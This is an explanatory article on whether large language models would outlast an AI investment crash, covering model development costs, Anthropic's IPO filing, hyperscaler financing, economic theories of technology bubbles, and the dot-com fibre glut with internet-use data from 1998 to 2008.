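# Whether large language models would outlast an investment crash

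## What it means for a technology to outlast an investment bubble

An investment bubble is a period in which investors pay more for assets than the income from those assets can later justify. The boom in artificial intelligence (AI) that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 looks like a bubble to many people. Many expect it to end as the dot-com boom did, with investors losing heavily but the technology surviving and slowly becoming part of everyday tools.

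Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, published a version of this view in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), Sharma considers the technology real but the investment excessive. He expects only a few of some 70,000 AI start-ups to survive and carry on the work, and thinks the productivity gains may take decades to appear. *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting* (Hernandez, 2026), published on 8 November, just after a $2.5 trillion sell-off, makes a comparison with smartphones, which outlasted Palm and BlackBerry, the companies that dominated the early market. Hernandez expects the big technology companies to absorb language models in much the same way.

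The claim that large language models would outlast an investment crash contains several predictions, and some could come true while others fail. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a language model is and whose money is at stake.

### What language models cost

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. By repeating this step, it produces answers, summaries or computer code. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The program makes predictions across an enormous body of text, and after each poor prediction the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. Our World in Data estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on over 2,000 times as much text as the English Wikipedia contains.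 Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

Developers pay for training before anyone uses the model, then pay a little more for inference with every request. In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their day, was growing two- to threefold a year. Estimates that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier* put the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

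The final training run accounts for less than half of the spending on computing to develop a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 23% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

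Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, $2.4 billion in costs to serve customers, and $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for developing future models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported a total computing bill of only $8.9 billion from the same filing, with less than a third of it for serving customers. These totals do not agree, perhaps because they count different things. By either count, Anthropic spent much more on building models than on running them.

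### Who funds whom

Suppose a software firm pays Anthropic for tokens. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so it passes much of the money on to cloud companies. The largest of these, the hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which earn large profits from older businesses such as retail, software and advertising. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda are newer companies that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowing. Both pay chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers.

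Most of this spending comes early, before any customer pays. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

For years the hyperscalers funded their investment with their own cash. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* explains that a firm usually spends its own cash first, because that is its cheapest source of finance, and raises outside money when its plans outgrow that cash. The hyperscalers' plans have now outgrown theirs. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was rising about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was rising about 23%. If those trends continued,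 capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. This is a simple extrapolation, and all five companies remained profitable.

Shareholders and lenders have filled the gap. The same five companies raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds between January and early June 2026, more than twice their total for 2025, according to Axios's *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Some of the borrowing is harder to see. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describe "shadow borrowing", in which separate vehicles borrow from private credit funds and insurers to build the infrastructure, and banks support the vehicles with funding lines. The Bank of England estimated a potential exposure of slightly more than $4 trillion by adding leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to the hyperscalers' ordinary debt,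 according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Anthropic has made longer commitments to its suppliers than its customers have made to it. It has agreed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and must pay much of that however little its customers use. Kahn points out that those customers can mostly cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic does have cash to fall back on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

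Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, because chipmakers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI labs that then commit to buying chips or computing from them. Quartz (2026) reported that the BIS had flagged these deals as poorly disclosed. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's servers, the cloud company can report $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Such deals need not be improper, and they may look far-sighted if paying customers arrive later, but until then they make demand hard to judge.

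### What can fall, and what falls with it

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price of an asset as a sum:

P = F + B

Here F is the fundamental value, meaning the income owners can expect from the asset, marked down for delay and risk. B is whatever buyers pay above that. Paying for B need not be foolish, since a buyer may expect to sell it on, but B then has to grow, on average, at the rate of return investors demand. If a $100 share contains $40 of bubble and investors want 10% a year, the $40 must grow to about $64 in five years, supported only by the next buyer's confidence. Nobody can observe F, so a price far above an estimate of F may mean a bubble, or that the estimate missed some real source of growth.

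F also includes only the income that reaches owners. A technology can be very useful to people who pay little for it, but that usefulness does not support the asset's price.

People use "the bubble bursts" for events of very different severity. In a sell-off, share prices fall and some people become poorer, but every machine keeps running as before. In a crash, both asset prices and new investment fall sharply and stay low, so companies cancel orders and leave data centres unbuilt. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes financial bubbles from overbuilding in the real economy and notes that they typically occur together. For example, American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay new lines and ran out of buyers for their bonds, and many went bankrupt before the panic of 1873.

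Bankruptcy transfers a company's assets to creditors or bargain hunters. If those assets earn more than they cost to run, the new owners have good reason to keep running them. A technology disappears only when people stop using it, because it costs more to operate than anyone will pay or because something better has replaced it.

### The four claims

The popular expectation contains these claims:

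1. Overinvestment: investors have put more into AI than the resulting income will justify.
2. Crash: asset prices and new investment will fall sharply and stay down.
3. Survival: existing language models, and the means to run them, will remain in use after a crash.
4. Gradual integration: language models will spread over years as features of ordinary products and work routines.

The overinvestment claim would be weakened if income from outside customers, excluding circular deals, repaid the cost of the chips and buildings within their working lives and left a normal return. That will take years to observe. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) offers an earlier hint, reporting that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This is only limited evidence against the claim, because revenue can lag behind volume when prices fall, and the price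 of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. Overinvestment may also be confined to some parts of the industry. Wang and Chen find solid earnings at the largest infrastructure firms, but bubble-like pricing among private model developers and thin-profit application companies.

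A prediction of a crash can be refuted only if it includes a size and a date. A reasonable version might be that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure will fall by half before 2030 and stay down for two years. It would count against this prediction if spending levelled off or just grew more slowly, and a bad month for AI shares would not be enough to confirm it.

A steep fall in use after a crash, with no recovery, would count against the survival claim if it happened because nobody could run the models at a price users would pay. The failure of a famous lab would not be enough if its customers moved to another provider. EconoFact suggests that a better technology could replace language models, as railways replaced canals. That would make the survival claim false as worded, even though a shortage of money would not be the cause.

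Gradual integration might not happen. Use could stall, or shrink once providers raise prices to cover their costs. Companies could also hand whole jobs to AI systems within two or three years, which would be too fast to call gradual.

Overinvestment does not always lead to a crash, because a hyperscaler with large profits elsewhere can carry a poor investment for a long time. A crash can also happen without overinvestment if higher borrowing costs stop projects that would have been profitable. Sharma expects the trigger to come from the bond market, and according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), government bond yields in several advanced economies were near two-decade highs in November.

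### What exactly would survive

"The technology" in the survival claim covers several things, with very different needs for money.

Knowledge and trained models need the least to survive a crash. A trained model is a set of files, and if its developer has published the parameters, as with open-weight models, anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy even if the developer fails. A closed model is company property, so if the company becomes insolvent, an administrator could sell the model or leave it unused. Know-how is harder to keep private. Denain and Wu point out that where most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer may be able to repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

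Hardware and buildings also remain after their owners fail, although chips age and a data centre without power or tenants earns nothing. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, so the collapse of one or two labs would not by itself empty the data centres.

Services are harder to sustain because somebody has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs every month. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times the direct cost of serving its customers, which is encouraging. But that is one company in an exceptional half-year, and a lab that stopped improving its models might have to lower its prices to compete with one that kept improving them.

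Of everything discussed here, building better models depends most on new investment. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing for 2026 alone. A crash could cut short the development of better models even if every existing model kept running.

### Other expectations

Some people reject the dot-com story and deny that the technology would survive a crash, arguing that it would shrink along with the money. They can point to customers who are free to leave, revenue that partly circulates among the companies themselves, and prices that may not cover the full cost of developing the services. But heavy losses alone would not prove them right. People would have to drop the services, or providers would have to be unable to sustain them, even after bankruptcies had written off the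 cost of building everything.

Others expect no crash because they think revenue will catch up with spending. Anthropic's first-half revenue was up 1,300% from a year earlier, and its third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, exceeded that of the first two quarters combined. Growth at that rate can make spending look modest in hindsight. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. But Anthropic tells investors that it expects its growth rate to decline, and it has still made commitments on the assumption that revenue will keep growing quickly.

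A third group accepts the crash and most of the claim that language models would survive it, but worries that progress would slow. Economists at the BIS modelled AI investment as a contest in which each company spends more because its rivals do, which shrinks the sector's combined surplus, possibly below zero. They warned that disappointing returns could cause a "protracted investment bust" (Fortune, 2026). People would then keep using existing models but wait longer for better ones.

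The last rival view is that AI is moving too fast for past booms to be much of a guide. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that works, the decades people took to adjust to railways or electricity may be a poor basis for predicting the next five years, and the claim that AI will be integrated gradually is the one most likely to be wrong. Even Sharma, who expects a bust, accepts that AI has spread faster than any innovation since the industrial revolution. Investors would not necessarily profit from that speed, since several suppliers could end up selling much the same AI, and most of the gain would then go to the people using it.

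## How theory explains a useful technology that loses investors money

Economists have several explanations for how investors can lose heavily on a technology while its users are unaffected. They disagree about whether anyone has to make a mistake for this to happen.

### A data centre that changes hands

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and expects it to last five years. Its investors could earn 8% a year on something equally risky, so a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents to them today, and a dollar due in two years about 86 cents. If the centre earns the same sum, C, every year after running costs, then:

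value today = C/1.08 + C/1.08² + C/1.08³ + C/1.08⁴ + C/1.08⁵ ≈ 4 × C

To be worth what it cost, the centre has to earn about $2.5 billion a year.

Now suppose that rivals build data centres too, and the price of computing falls until this one earns only $1 billion a year. It is then worth about $4 billion, so the owner has lost about $6 billion whether or not they sell it. If the owner has to sell quickly for $3 billion, the buyer collects $1 billion a year for five years, a return of nearly 20% a year. The servers keep running as before, so users see no change in the service, though they may pay less for it.

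The $10 billion is a sunk cost: nobody can get it back by switching the machines off, so it has no bearing on whether to keep them on. The owner should keep the centre open as long as

revenue > running costs

where running costs are whatever the owner would save by closing, such as electricity, staff and repairs. Epoch AI's cost estimates for a one-gigawatt site, scaled down, imply running costs of about $0.24 billion a year for a $10 billion one. The builder was therefore counting on revenue of about $2.74 billion and got $1.24 billion. Revenue would have to fall by another 80% before closing made sense. Even then, the owner might sell the chips to someone with cheaper electricity.

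The same test applies to a lab that rents the data centre, except that its running costs include rent. If customers pay less than it costs to rent the computers that serve them, the lab should stop offering the service, even though the building can stay open for another tenant. Cheap rents after a wave of bankruptcies would make it easier for the lab to cover its costs.

This reassuring result holds only until the chips wear out, because the money for new ones is not yet sunk. An income of $1 billion a year justifies spending at most $4 billion on a replacement. If equivalent chips cost no more than that by then, little changes. Otherwise capacity shrinks as old chips wear out, and prices rise until adding capacity is profitable again, so users might feel a crash years after investors do.

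### Who keeps the gains

In the example, competition turned the builder's expected profit into lower prices for customers. Value capture, the share of a technology's benefits that its makers keep as profit, is usually small. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that innovators in the post-war American economy kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation. They captured about 7% at first, and competition then reduced that share.

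Nordhaus also described assumptions that could have justified the share prices of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year at no cost, and entrepreneurs had kept 90% of the benefit, their companies should have gained about $6 trillion in value, which is close to what they did gain between 1995 and 2000. The assumed productivity growth was optimistic, and 90% was far more than innovators have historically kept.

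In Colossus in September 2025, the venture investor Jerry Neumann applied this argument to AI by comparing it to container shipping. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and by about 1965 every large shipping line saw the advantages and was entering the business. Owners spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972. Capacity exceeded demand for years, a rate war squeezed profits, and the gains went to companies that shipped goods, such as IKEA and Walmart. Personal computers, by contrast, made fortunes because hardly anyone took them seriously in the 1970s, which gave Apple several years before IBM entered the market. Neumann expects AI's makers to get no such head start because everybody saw the technology coming.

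Anthropic's accounts fit this awkwardly, because its margin over the cost of serving customers is wider than one would expect in a price war. But it can't easily stop spending on new models while its rivals continue, and competition can take away a lab's profit through that spending as well as through lower prices. Nordhaus's average also doesn't show what any single company will earn, since it includes a few firms that kept a great deal and many that kept nothing.

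EconoFact calls it a "profitability bust" when a technology delivers real gains but too few of those gains reach the investors who paid for it. Companies that use AI well could then prosper while those that sell it shrink and merge.

### Could prices collapse without a mistake?

The builder in the example made the mistake of overlooking the competition. After the dot-com crash, financial economists looked for explanations more satisfying than "investors went crazy", as Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) puts it. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) proposed one of the best known, in which share prices soar and collapse even though every investor is rational.

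The model economy has a very large old sector and a tiny new one. The new sector uses an invention that may raise or lower productivity, by an amount nobody can observe directly. People gradually learn about this effect by watching the new sector, and they decide whether to convert the whole economy to the invention, which would be expensive and irreversible.

Let m be the best current estimate of the productivity gain and s² the uncertainty around it. A is roughly the number of years over which the gain will compound, and γ (gamma) measures how much investors dislike risk. While the invention is confined to the small sector and has no prospect of spreading, the price of a new-sector share relative to book value (the capital behind it) is:

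log(price ÷ book value) = base + A·m + ½A²s²

Uncertainty about growth raises this price, because growth compounds. A firm with even odds of growing at 0% or at 20% every year for ten years will, on average, reach 3.6 times its original size, compared with 2.6 times for a firm certain to grow at 10%. If a bet on the firm fails, each investor loses only a small part of their savings.

People convert the economy once the estimated gain is large enough to outweigh the cost and the danger:

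m ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)A·s²

Here κ (kappa) is the fraction of capital lost in converting. In Pástor and Veronesi's main simulation, the threshold works out at nearly four percentage points of extra productivity. After conversion, the price becomes:

log(price ÷ book value) = base + A·m + ½A²s² − γA²s²

The extra term arises because the whole economy now depends on the invention. If it disappoints, new-sector shares do badly just when everyone is poorer, and investors can't protect themselves by holding a mix of other shares. They therefore demand a higher return, so they pay less for new-sector shares. At the main simulation's settings, a new-sector share is worth about 80% less if people narrowly decide to convert than if they narrowly decide against it, even though expected profits are almost the same.

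Together, these effects produce a boom and a bust. Good news about the invention raises expected profits, and prices climb. More good news makes conversion likely, so a private risk starts to become an economy-wide one. Eventually this outweighs the better profits, and prices fall. Investors do not foresee the fall. Only about 2% of the simulated inventions ended in conversion, and the bubble appears when those are viewed alone, in hindsight. Across all 50,000 simulated histories, investors earned the returns they expected.

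If this is right, a collapse in share prices can be a side effect of the technology's success. In the model, even the rejected inventions continue on a small scale, as airships and direct-current motors have in reality.

Pástor and Veronesi found some support in the data. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index's beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the rest of the market, rose from 1.0 to 2.0. The beta of American railway shares rose similarly in the 1850s. Betas would be expected to rise this way if risk were spreading from one sector to the whole economy.

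### The trouble with the rational account

In the simple version of the model, people decide whether to convert on a single date fixed in advance. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original code and found that the bubble in prices depends on this assumption. Just before the fixed date, one more piece of good news can change the expected decision from never converting to converting immediately, so the economy-wide risk arrives all at once. When people can convert at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected date a little closer, the risk builds gradually, and prices rise throughout.

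The 2009 paper includes a version with free timing and reports that it behaves much the same. But the chart for that version shows price divided by book value, which falls partly because book value is growing so fast. Gutierrez and Ready plotted returns instead and found no bust. They also found none in 16 combinations of settings, although more extreme settings can produce one in some cases.

They also checked whether share prices in real markets fell while profits were still improving, the pattern that would identify the mechanism. During the dot-com crash, profitability fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the profitability and share prices of AI companies rose together, even though firms were already adopting AI widely. Their data end before the autumn 2026 sell-off, but the theoretical objection doesn't depend on it.

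This is a serious problem for the model as an explanation of crashes, and it also weakens a more recent argument built on the model. In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. For the case where prices are rational, they rely on Pástor and Veronesi, and they don't answer the objection about timing. They also accept that nobody can know when the correction will come and that prices could be higher after it than they are now, which makes their forecast very hard to prove wrong.

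Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge another gap in their model. Its new sector is too small for anyone to overbuild, so the model might explain falling share prices but not unused optical fibre or empty data centres. In Gârleanu, Panageas and Yu's *Technological Growth and Asset Pricing* (2012), by contrast, firms must invest before they can use a new technology, and valuations rise and fall as firms turn opportunities to grow into installed equipment.

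### When investors are too optimistic

Accounts based on irrational optimism easily explain overbuilding. Overconfident investors push share prices up, high share prices make it cheap to raise money, and companies build more than customers will pay for. Pessimists may be unable to stop this, because betting against a rising share is risky and sometimes impossible. Wang and Chen add that some sophisticated traders would rather profit from a bubble than bet against it. Prices fall when confidence fades, which can happen without any change in the technology.

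This account is weak because it can explain almost any price after the fact. Nobody can observe an asset's fundamental value, so when an AI share looks too expensive, investors may be deluded or the estimate of its value may be poor. Wang and Chen stress that no valuation test can fully separate the two. The theory therefore explains how a useful technology can lose its investors money, but it can't establish that AI is such a case.

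Investors' optimism may have lasting benefits even if valuations later fall. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy that could settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Overvaluation can move it from the low level to the high one by encouraging investment. If valuations fall before capital passes a threshold, the economy slides back. If they fall afterward, the equipment remains and workers end up with higher wages than at the low level. This is a possibility derived from a model, and no one knows where the threshold lies for AI.

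### Perez's sequence

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, thinks bubbles of this kind are a normal part of how economies absorb such revolutions. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) describes a process that takes more than half a century. In the installation period, which lasts two or three decades, financiers abandon mature industries and fund newcomers, many of which fail. The successes attract more money than good projects can use. People start buying shares to resell them, and prices stop reflecting profits and eventually collapse. In the deployment period that follows, established companies spread the technology through the rest of the economy.

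According to this theory, patient investors might never build enough of a railway or telecommunications network, because it is of limited use until it reaches most places and takes years to become profitable. A bubble funds the network because speculators who hope to sell within months don't mind the wait. The network remains after they lose their money.

Perez identifies five such revolutions:

| Began | Main technologies | Bubble | Collapse | Deployment |
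|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry, canals | Canal mania | 1793 | "Great British Leap" |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | Several, around world trade routes | 1890–93 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| 1908 | Cars, oil, mass production | Roaring Twenties | 1929 | Boom after the Second World War |
| 1971 | Computing, digital communications | Internet mania, then a credit boom | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still to come in 2009 |

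The theory rests on only five cases. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, a friendly review of Perez's book setting out the theory, Roehner (2003) pointed out that a mechanism with more than five adjustable parts can't be tested on five observations. Most of the book's evidence was also descriptive, with little data. Perez called the results tentative and has warned against reading the sequence mechanically.

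In the latest case, Perez's account of the turning point has changed over time. Her book, published in 2002, treated the dot-com crash as the turning point between installation and deployment. By 2009 she had added the financial crisis, making it a "double bubble". In 2019, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery, she compared the present with the 1930s and wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age. A 2022 piece listed in Perez's *Articles and Blogs* is about why the installation period has lasted so long. She mainly blames China's role and the detachment of global finance. These may be good explanations, but a theory whose turning point can move by two decades is of little help in predicting how long a recovery from an AI crash would take. Her own table also shows a long delay after the 1929 crash, with deployment beginning only after the Second World War.

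It isn't clear where AI belongs in the sequence. Neumann uses Perez's phases to argue that AI is a late product of the computing revolution, with the big fortunes already made. If AI is instead the start of a sixth revolution, it could have decades of installation ahead, and a crash in the next few years might be one of the smaller ones that Perez says often come before the main collapse.

### Why debt makes it worse

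The dot-com losses fell mostly on shareholders. Perez notes that the losses stayed largely within the Nasdaq, and that sharp interest rate cuts helped keep the recession short. The credit boom that ended in 2007–08 did far more damage.

If shareholders supplied all the money for the $10 billion data centre, they lose $6 billion, and the company carries on with smaller dividends. If shareholders instead put in $3 billion and a bank lent $7 billion, repayable in equal instalments over five years at 8%, the company owes the bank about $1.75 billion a year but earns only $1 billion. It will default, perhaps in the first year, even though its revenue is five times its running costs. The shareholders lose their entire investment, and the bank loses about $3 billion.

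The bank's loss then spreads to other borrowers and lenders. Suppose the bank must hold $1 of its own capital for every $10 it lends, and before the default it had $100 billion of loans and exactly the $10 billion of capital required. It now has $7 billion, which supports only $70 billion of loans, so it must find new capital or get rid of about $27 billion of its remaining $97 billion of loans. Some of the borrowers who can't renew their loans will have nothing to do with AI. And if the bank sells the data centre in a hurry for $3 billion, other lenders will discover that the data centres backing their own loans are worth less too.

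Financing through shares also carries risks. Andersson and colleagues warn that investment funds may have to sell other assets when savers withdraw their money, and that governments and central banks have less room to limit the damage than they had after the dot-com crash. But a company can cut its dividend without anyone's permission, whereas a missed loan payment gives lenders, often many at once, the right to act.

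Debt is also the most likely way for an investor's loss to affect users. An owner who expects to hand a data center over to the bank has little reason to replace failed chips, and creditors fighting over it in court may leave it idle. Once a new owner buys it free of the old debt, it can again stay open if revenue covers just the running costs.

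## The dot-com crash and what kept growing after it

The dot-com crash is a good test of whether a technology can survive a collapse in investment, because researchers kept measuring internet use throughout it.

### The fall in prices and investment

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, sold shares to the public on 9 August 1995. The Nasdaq then rose more than 500%, to a peak of 5,132 on 10 March 2000. By 23 September 2002 it had fallen 77%, to 1,185, and it did not regain its peak until 2015. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, put the loss of market value at $4.4 trillion.

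New investment fell even further. Investors committed $15.1 billion to venture capital funds for internet companies in the last quarter of 1999, but only $283 million, about 2% as much, in the third quarter of 2001. About 44 internet companies went public in the third quarter of 1999, and none did in the last quarter of 2000.

Goldfarb and colleagues blame a strategy called "Get Big Fast", in which an internet company spent heavily to capture its market before anyone else could. Venture capitalists copied one another's bets on it because nobody would know the results for a few years. At Christmas 1999, online sales were two or three times the previous year's, but few of the companies made a profit. Venture capitalists could then have backed smaller, cheaper companies, and their deals did shrink. But outside investors couldn't easily see which strategy a fund was following, and they knew that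 fund managers share in gains but not in losses, so they pulled out of venture funds altogether. This explanation comes from a model, and the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, but it plausibly explains how a crash can cut off money for good projects along with bad ones.

Telecom companies were meanwhile building networks for the internet traffic they expected. siliconindia's *And God Said* reports that about a dozen carriers built 41 fibre-optic networks across the United States within a few years. They raised much of the money by selling junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), Andrew Odlyzko, who studied network traffic at AT&T and later at the University of Minnesota, estimated that the industry spent $150 billion on unnecessary American networks and another $50 billion elsewhere.

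### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Investors and builders justified the spending with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic, rather than the data they carried.

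Simple arithmetic would have disproved the claim that traffic was doubling every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the 15 terabytes a month that the American internet backbone, its main long-distance network, carried at the end of 1994. After six years of growth at the claimed rate, each of 500 million users would have been moving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic did grow at the claimed rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year.

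Planners also applied the growth rate of the internet to the whole network, although the internet was a small part of it. At the end of 1997, by the figures in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the internet accounted for 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling yearly. Private data lines, mostly for companies, accounted for 45% and were growing 40% a year, and telephone calls for the other 45%, growing 10% a year. If total demand in 1997 was 100, then four years later it should have been:

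10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 160 + 173 + 66 ≈ 399

That is a fourfold increase, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual increase. Over the same four years, carriers increased the length of their long-distance fibre fivefold. New equipment could also send many colours of light down a single strand, each carrying its own data, which raised each strand's potential capacity about a hundredfold. Together, these changes multiplied potential capacity by about 500.

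The fivefold increase in fibre alone would have roughly matched demand. Most of the glut came from better equipment at the ends of the cables, which let each strand carry far more traffic than its builders needed. Odlyzko considered the industry's business plans unrealistic, but said the technology had delivered what they called for.

### How much fibre stayed dark

Dark fibre carries no signal because it has no working equipment attached. In early 2001, the research firm KMI counted 78 million miles of fibre in place, 20 million of them laid in the previous year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Laying down the line*. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives KMI's total for the United States at the end of 2001 as 170 million kilometres, or about 106 million miles. These totals count each strand separately, and one cable can contain 432 strands. Only 23% of the American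 total was in long-distance networks, where the glut was worst.

Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, a Fortune article, wrote that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the bubble burst. Smith gives no source, and Fortune says it used generative AI to help with the first draft. Estimates from nearer the time vary widely:

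- In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% of fibre in the ground was active.
- In 2002, Dreazen reported an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that American carriers were using 2.7% of their fibre.
- The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre, according to Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*
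- In about 2003, TeleGeography estimated that 10% of fibres carried traffic, and that carriers were using only 10% of the available channels on those.

The last estimate means that carriers were using about 1% of potential capacity, even though 10% of their fibres were lit. Smith's range fits some of these figures, but they are from at least a year before the date he gives, and Merrill Lynch's estimate implies that only 65% of fibres were dark.

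Not all of this unused fibre was a mistake. Carriers spend most of their money on rights of way and digging, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. They also build networks for peak traffic, so average use is normally low. Merrill Lynch put the normal average at about 15% of capacity, compared with 10.7% in 2002. By that measure, the equipment in service wasn't far below its usual load, and the excess was in dark strands and unused channels.

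It was still enough to bankrupt many of the companies that built the networks. Leasing a standard data line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in early 2000 and $200,000 two years later, according to TeleGeography figures in Light Reading. Prices across all long-distance routes fell by an average of about 70% over two years. Communications of the ACM counted more than 60 telecom bankruptcies. Dreazen's list includes Global Crossing, 360networks and XO Communications, and WorldCom was already in trouble over $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

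Level 3, another network builder, lost more than 95% of its share value but survived. A group led by the investor Warren Buffett put in $500 million, which Level 3 used to start buying weaker rivals. Dreazen warned that companies emerging from bankruptcy free of debt might undercut those still repaying theirs and cause a second wave of failures. Customers could lease the Los Angeles line for a ninth of its old price.

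Companies slowly found uses for the cables. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (April 2006) reported that some companies had bought dark fibre cheaply, that carriers were lighting more of it, and that the glut was starting to shrink. But companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade. Much of the old capacity stayed dark even after construction picked up again, and nobody had a clear idea how much.

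### What people did with the internet

Internet use grew almost without interruption. In the table below, the share of adults online comes from Pew Research Center's *Internet use*. The backbone figures are December estimates from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, also given in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. The ESnet figures are June totals for a US government network that serves research laboratories, and Odlyzko calls them the longest available run of reliable traffic statistics. The retail shares come from the U.S. Census Bureau. A dash marks a missing figure.

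| Year | US adults online | US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | ESnet traffic, terabytes in June | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | – | 5,000–8,000 | 8.8 | – |
| 1999 | – | 10,000–16,000 | 18.8 | – |
| 2000 (Nasdaq peaks at 5,132) | 52% | 20,000–35,000 | 35.7 | – |
| 2001 | 55% | 40,000–70,000 | 43 | – |
| 2002 (Nasdaq falls to 1,185) | 59% | 80,000–140,000 | 103 | – |
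| 2003 | 61% | – | 166 | – |
| 2004 | 63% | – | 282 | 2.0% (fourth quarter) |
| 2005 | 68% | – | 470 | 2.4% |
| 2006 | 71% | – | 1,210 | 2.7% |
| 2007 | 74% | – | 2,670 | – |
| 2008 | 74% | – | – | 3.3% (second quarter) |

While the Nasdaq lost three-quarters of its value, traffic on the commercial internet backbone roughly quadrupled. The backbone figures are rough because most internet providers kept their traffic secret, but the ESnet measurements show a similar pattern. ESnet's growth is weaker evidence, though, because taxpayers fund it and it was never likely to run out of money in a stock market crash.

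Some of the figures do show a slowdown. ESnet's traffic grew only 20% in the year to June 2001, and Pew Research Center (2003) found that the share of Americans online was relatively flat during 2002. But Pew also found that online banking and auctions had grown more than any other activity, so people were trusting the internet with their money while investors were pulling out. These figures can't show how quickly use would have grown without the crash.

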